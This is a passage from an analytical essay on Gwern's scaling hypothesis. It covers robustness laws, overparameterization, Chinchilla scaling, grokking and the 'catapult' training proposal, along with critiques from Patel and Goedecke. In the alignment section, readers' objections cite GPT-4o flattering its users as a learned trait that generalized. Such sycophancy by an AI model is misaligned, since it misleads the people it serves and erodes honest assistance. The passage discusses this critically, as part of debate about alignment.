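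The theorem assumes that the inputs obey the kind of concentration inequality that Donoho discussed, rescaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. This assumption links his lecture mathematically to the case for large networks. However, a larger d here increases the number of parameters needed, which scales with nd. For 60,000 digit images with 784 pixels each, nd is about 47 million.

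Real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, so Bubeck and Sellke also made a prediction using an effective dimension of 15 to 150. Their estimate, which they called "highly speculative", was that a robust digit classifier would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments by other researchers, accuracy under attack had jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, while existing networks trained for robustness had 100 million to 1 billion.

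The law gives a minimum size for a smooth fit to noisy data, but a model of that size isn't guaranteed to generalize. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough by building a function that has a small bump at each training point and is zero everywhere else. This function is smooth and fits every label, but it predicts zero for almost any new input. The law also doesn't apply to a model whose training stops before it fits the noise. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to more kinds of data, including sequences in which each example depends on the one before.

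Gwern treats resistance to adversarial examples as another blessing of scale in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*. He pictures a network as dividing the space of inputs with flat boundaries that ought to curve. A small change can then move an input across a boundary into the wrong region. Approximating the curve takes a great many flat pieces, and each piece requires parameters. This would explain why defenses keep failing, since they fix particular weak points but leave the boundaries too straight elsewhere. He suggests that a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion parameters, about 570 times as many as it has, and he doubts that enough data exist to train such a model in the usual way.

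The flat boundaries are Gwern's interpretation, but the proof counts functions and also applies to curved boundaries. His figure for GPT-3 takes an estimate that was already speculative for images and applies it to text, and he labels his essay's overall thesis "unlikely".

### Whether generalization needs overparameterization

One objection to Gwern's position is that a well-regularized network can learn a general solution without overfitting first, so massive overparameterization is unnecessary. The last column of the regression table supports the first claim, since the peak at the threshold disappears with the best penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) likewise says that researchers should no longer expect double descent in well-regularized networks.

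But the second half doesn't follow from the first, because removing the peak changes the shape of the error curve without settling which size has the lowest error. In the table, smaller models are still better after regularization. In Hastie and colleagues' analysis, when small models leave out relevant features, the best regularized model has about as many parameters as examples. When the data are many noisy measurements of a few hidden variables, the best model is very large and the best penalty is close to zero. Whether overparameterization is needed therefore depends on the structure of the particular problem.

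Wilson gives an example in which extra parameters are useful but not always needed. He fitted curves with a 15th-order polynomial and penalized the higher-order terms more heavily. For every problem and amount of data he tried, the penalized polynomial did at least as well as a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized 15th-order one. The penalty kept the curve simple when the true pattern was simple, while leaving the extra terms available for complicated patterns.

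Many large models are not overparameterized. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting ImageNet's million or so training images in 1,000 categories could take a billion parameters, more than many networks for that task had, and concluded that the classical U-shaped curve described these networks better. Wilson says that large language models are often not overparameterized either, and double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how their performance changes with size. Their gains from extra parameters probably belong to the first descent, where a larger model does better because it can represent more of the real pattern.

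## How the idea supports the argument for scaling

Gwern's 2020 argument for scaling started from GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI trained both models only to predict the next token of text. GPT-3's loss was close to the curve that OpenAI had fitted to much smaller models, although Gwern had expected the gains from size to tail off by about 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 could also learn a task, such as unscrambling anagrams, from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters.

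In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern grouped this with similar results from games, robotics and image recognition, and called the pattern the blessings of scale. He took it as support for the scaling hypothesis, the idea that once researchers have a design they can enlarge fairly uniformly, increasingly sophisticated behavior will emerge as they train bigger networks on more data and tasks.

### From lower loss to new abilities

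A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss to the resources used in training. For the GPT-3 family, OpenAI fitted

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048),

where C is computing power in petaflop/s-days (10^15 operations a second for a day). GPT-3 used 3,640 of these, which gives a loss of 1.73. A thousand times as much computing power would lower the loss by 28%, to 1.24, and halving it would take about 1.9 million times as much. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* treats such small exponents as a sign of poor returns.

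Gwern thought that small drops in loss could matter a lot, because a model learns the easy parts of prediction first. It learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. The errors that remain are rare, and avoiding them takes something like understanding. In one of his examples, a model has to predict the word "she" in a sentence about Janelle, who ate some ice cream because she likes sweet things. A model that guesses "he" or "she" at random loses one bit on the whole sentence, or about 0.014 bits per character. People can predict English text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argued that the gap between models and people must contain all the reasoning and common sense that models still lacked.

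Branwen mixes units when he writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, and the second uses natural logarithms. In the second figure's units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the drop was nearer 25%. The correction doesn't weaken his forecast, because it means that another thousandfold increase in computing power would cut the loss by about the same proportion as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

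The argument's weak point is the step from lower loss to greater ability. Gwern says that the argument from prediction never convinced him before GPT-3 and felt "too much like a magic trick". Training might have needed more text than exists, or models might have gone on absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 eased those worries, but nobody can tell from the loss curve which abilities will appear at which loss. Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively, and when he asks what larger models would learn, he answers "I don't know." A forecast of "more sophisticated behavior", with no list of abilities and no dates, is much harder to refute than a forecast of the loss.

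GPT-3 provides fairly direct evidence about parameters. OpenAI trained eight versions, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, and the larger versions generally made better use of examples in the prompt. They also used more computing power, since every token passes through more parameters. But the amount of data stayed the same, so the improvement is a blessing in p, the number of parameters, at least over that range.

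### Blessings that come from data

Many of Gwern's other examples vary the data. In the game CoinRun, for instance, agents needed to train on thousands of levels before they could cope with new ones. CoinRun and the other Procgen games generate their levels automatically, so researchers can add levels without changing the network. An agent trained on a few hundred levels can do well by learning what to do in each one, but when there are thousands, it is easier to learn a general skill such as timing a jump.

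Dactyl, OpenAI's robot hand, is a similar case. OpenAI trained its network on millions of simulated variations of the hand and its surroundings. No single way of moving worked in all of them, so the network learned to probe its environment and adjust. Gwern also notes that language models overfit when researchers fine-tune them on a few datasets but improve markedly with enough variety. Each case requires more varied training but not a larger p.

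Data also became more important in language modeling itself. Based on its 2020 scaling laws, OpenAI had favored training very large models on relatively little text. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which took about the same computing power to train but had four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the training text. DeepMind concluded that developers should increase parameters and data together.

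*Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025) traces how the ratio of training tokens to parameters has changed. GPT-3 trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, while Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, trained on about 1,900. Companies train small models for so long because they are cheaper to run once customers are using them. Even GPT-3 had fewer parameters than training tokens, and these small models have far fewer, so "overparameterized" is a poor description of them.

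Recent mixture-of-experts models make the ratio of training tokens to parameters harder to interpret because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K3, an open model, has just under 3 trillion parameters but uses about 50 billion for each token. If it trained on 25 trillion tokens, a plausible figure for a model of its size, that would be about 8 tokens per stored parameter but about 500 per parameter used for a given token.

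Gwern uses "overparameterized" in more than one way. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, he calls GPT-3 "highly overparameterized" because engineers can shrink it a great deal after training, but he later calls current networks "highly under-parameterized" because they have too few parameters to resist adversarial examples. Both can be true, since a network may have more parameters than its present behavior needs but fewer than robust behavior would need. Neither use means having enough parameters to fit the training data exactly.

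### The catapult proposal

Gwern began *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* in April 2024 and released it in June 2026. He proposes to reverse the trend toward small models and large datasets by training a network of more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on about 100 million words. At 100 trillion, the network would have a million parameters for every word. He arrives at this proposal by comparing language models with people, who have perhaps 100 trillion connections in the brain, learn from much less text and memorize little of it.

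His model for how this might work is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. In the original experiments, a small network trained on simple arithmetic soon solved all the training problems but got almost all new ones wrong. After much more training, it began to solve the new ones too.

Google PAIR, a research group that publishes interactive explanations of machine learning, describes how weight decay can cause this. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors both correct answers and small weights. Memorizing the training data may need larger weights than using the general rule. If so, the penalty keeps pushing the network toward the rule even after the training errors have gone. The test loss drops suddenly, but most of the weights change smoothly from one solution to the other.

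*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* shows that other penalties can have the same effect if they favor a property of some solution that generalizes. For example, a penalty that favors setting most weights to zero can cause grokking when a solution with few nonzero weights generalizes. Extra depth can also cause grokking or remove it without any explicit penalty, so adding parameters doesn't always help.

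The catapult effect involves the learning rate, η. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss landscape, the loss is roughly ½λx², where x is the distance from the bottom and λ measures how sharply the valley curves. Each step of gradient descent changes x to

(1 − ηλ)x.

If η is 0.1, each step in a broad valley with λ = 5 halves the distance to the bottom. In a narrow valley with λ = 30, each step doubles the distance and lands on the opposite side, so the network soon leaves the valley. A high learning rate can therefore throw a network out of narrow valleys and still let it settle in broad ones.

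Gwern suggests that memorized solutions sit in narrow valleys, because they depend on many precise parameter values, and that general solutions sit in broader ones. He would raise the learning rate to push the network out of a valley, lower it to let the network settle, and repeat the cycle many times. The extra parameters are meant to provide smooth paths between valleys and to average over a huge family of models, so the proposal depends on both supposed benefits of large p, in optimization and in generalization. However, the low-loss paths found between trained networks don't show that a network can move from a memorized solution to a general one.

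The small dataset keeps the computation manageable. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so if each word is roughly one token, a pass through 100 million words with 100 trillion parameters takes about 6 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A thousand passes would take about 190 times as much as GPT-3. In *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI*, Goedecke points out that such a run would look like a failure until it succeeded, and that a company might have to keep paying for months without visible progress.

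Gwern proposes a cheaper test using arithmetic. Researchers would set aside the 0.1% of problems that are hardest for an existing language model, then train small models with many different learning-rate schedules. They would look for a schedule that makes the error on hard problems fall faster as training scales up, even if the error starts out higher. Suppose one schedule gives an error proportional to C^(−0.1), where C is computing power, and another starts with twice the error but improves as C^(−0.2). The second catches up after C increases about a thousandfold. Researchers would then examine the network trained with the best schedule to check that it had really learned a method for arithmetic.

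He also suggests trying the schedule on small image classifiers and testing whether they resist adversarial examples. If one did, much of its robustness would be due to the schedule, because a small network doesn't have a huge number of parameters that could explain it.

### Whether more parameters can replace data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that larger models can't come close to human sample efficiency. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. He uses the formula from the Chinchilla paper,

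L = E + A/p^α + B/T^β,

where T is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little data.

Training compute is roughly proportional to p × T. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when αA/p^α = βB/T^β. At that point the parameter term is β/α times the data term, so together they equal (1 + β/α) × B/T^β. If p becomes infinite, the parameter term disappears, and the data term can grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the loss is back where it started. The amount of data can therefore shrink by a factor of

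(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5. A model that had needed 10 trillion tokens would still need 1.2 trillion, almost 6,000 times Patel's figure for a person. The exact constants matter little. Researchers at Epoch AI later refitted the Chinchilla data and got exponents of about 0.35 and 0.37, which give a factor of about 7.

Patel estimates that people are thousands to millions of times more data-efficient than neural networks. Counting everything a child sees and hears would narrow the gap, but he argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence with much less sensory input. He also does not think that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Gwern also rejects the sensory data argument, though he notes that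 networks seem about as efficient as people in some narrow comparisons, such as learning to translate a language from a single grammar book.

Gwern replies to Patel that the Chinchilla law describes the best use of computing power for one kind of training and doesn't limit what other kinds can do. DeepMind fitted it to older networks with mostly conventional settings, and an infinite network lies far outside the range of the data. The formula also assumes that all the training text is new, while the catapult proposal depends on many passes through the same text.

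This is a fair reply to the claim that no amount of enlargement could work, but the proposal still needs evidence of a far larger gain than anyone has shown. Gwern cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues, who combined repeated passes, much heavier weight decay, larger models and ensembles. They estimated that, at the limit of this approach, training on 200 million tokens would match their baseline recipe trained on about a billion. Part of this fivefold gain came from ensembles and regularization rather than from making one model bigger, and none of it required a high cyclical learning rate to move the network into a new valley.

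Goedecke mentions two less encouraging results. BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on very little text, has run for four years without producing a leap in generalization, and an experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model on limited data showed no large jump either. He expects Gwern to say that these models were too small or hadn't trained for long enough. That could be true, but then only a very expensive experiment could count against the full proposal. The arithmetic test is more useful because it could fail without costing much to run.

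### The claim about AI safety

Gwern thinks that a catapulted model could help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the values people intend. He argues that most improvements in capability are too brittle to help much, because a chatbot may give acceptable answers today for reasons that won't hold in new situations. A model that had truly generalized from a large body of writing on morality might instead learn the values behind it, as a decent adult does. He also expects such a model to be easier to inspect, since it would rely on compact methods instead of many memorized cases. He says this wouldn't solve alignment in general but would be "a good starting point".

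Readers of the essay disputed the diagnosis. One argued that poor generalization isn't the main problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o became known for flattering its users. It did so even in conversations unlike its training data, so the wrong trait had generalized well. On this view, the main problem is that developers can't predict which goals a model will learn from its training, and a more creative model would make prediction harder. Another reader argued that many training methods lead toward high capability, but nothing comparable leads a model toward a particular set of values.

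These objections expose a gap in Gwern's argument. A general rule for addition is correct whatever anyone wants, so a network that learns it will give the right answers. But writing about morality contains many conflicting rules, and a network could learn to predict all of them without adopting any. Better generalization might make a good set of values more dependable, but it doesn't explain how training would select that set.

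### The forecast after six years

In 2020, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would set off a race to build models 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much data of many kinds and then taught thousands of tasks, such as coding, through trial and error. In October 2025 he added a note to the essay answering, "Roughly, yes." He had wrongly thought such a race unlikely because the scaling hypothesis was so unpopular. His expectation that results would keep improving with scale was more accurate. By late 2026, language models were working as reliable agents on long tasks.

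But this success can't show how much of the improvement came from parameters, because almost everything else changed too. Patel roughly estimates that leading models have 5 trillion parameters, almost 30 times as many as GPT-3, while their training data has grown between about 30-fold and several hundredfold. Kimi K3 uses fewer than a third as many parameters per token as GPT-3 did. Patel attributes most of the recent progress to more and better data, including work that companies commission from experts in each field. He notes that open models trail the leading closed ones by only about four months, which he thinks is possible because competitors can copy data through a model's outputs much more easily than they can copy training methods.

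Goedecke credits the biggest recent advances mostly to reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and to automated reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. He says that OpenAI's attempt to build a much larger GPT-4 fell short of expectations, and that the company released the result as GPT-4.5 instead of GPT-5. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* adds that models improved smoothly with scale only after researchers had removed other obstacles, including poor infrastructure and numerical instability. Some of the apparent benefit of size therefore depended on years of engineering.

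Gwern's own later forecasts also had a mixed record. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he predicted that dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, would grow no larger than Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM. He expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT soon changed their minds, and he later called this expectation his most important wrong prediction. He also predicted that the largest vision models would become resistant to adversarial examples simply by growing. In a 2025 note, he called that "not yet proven", partly because researchers had turned to smaller models.
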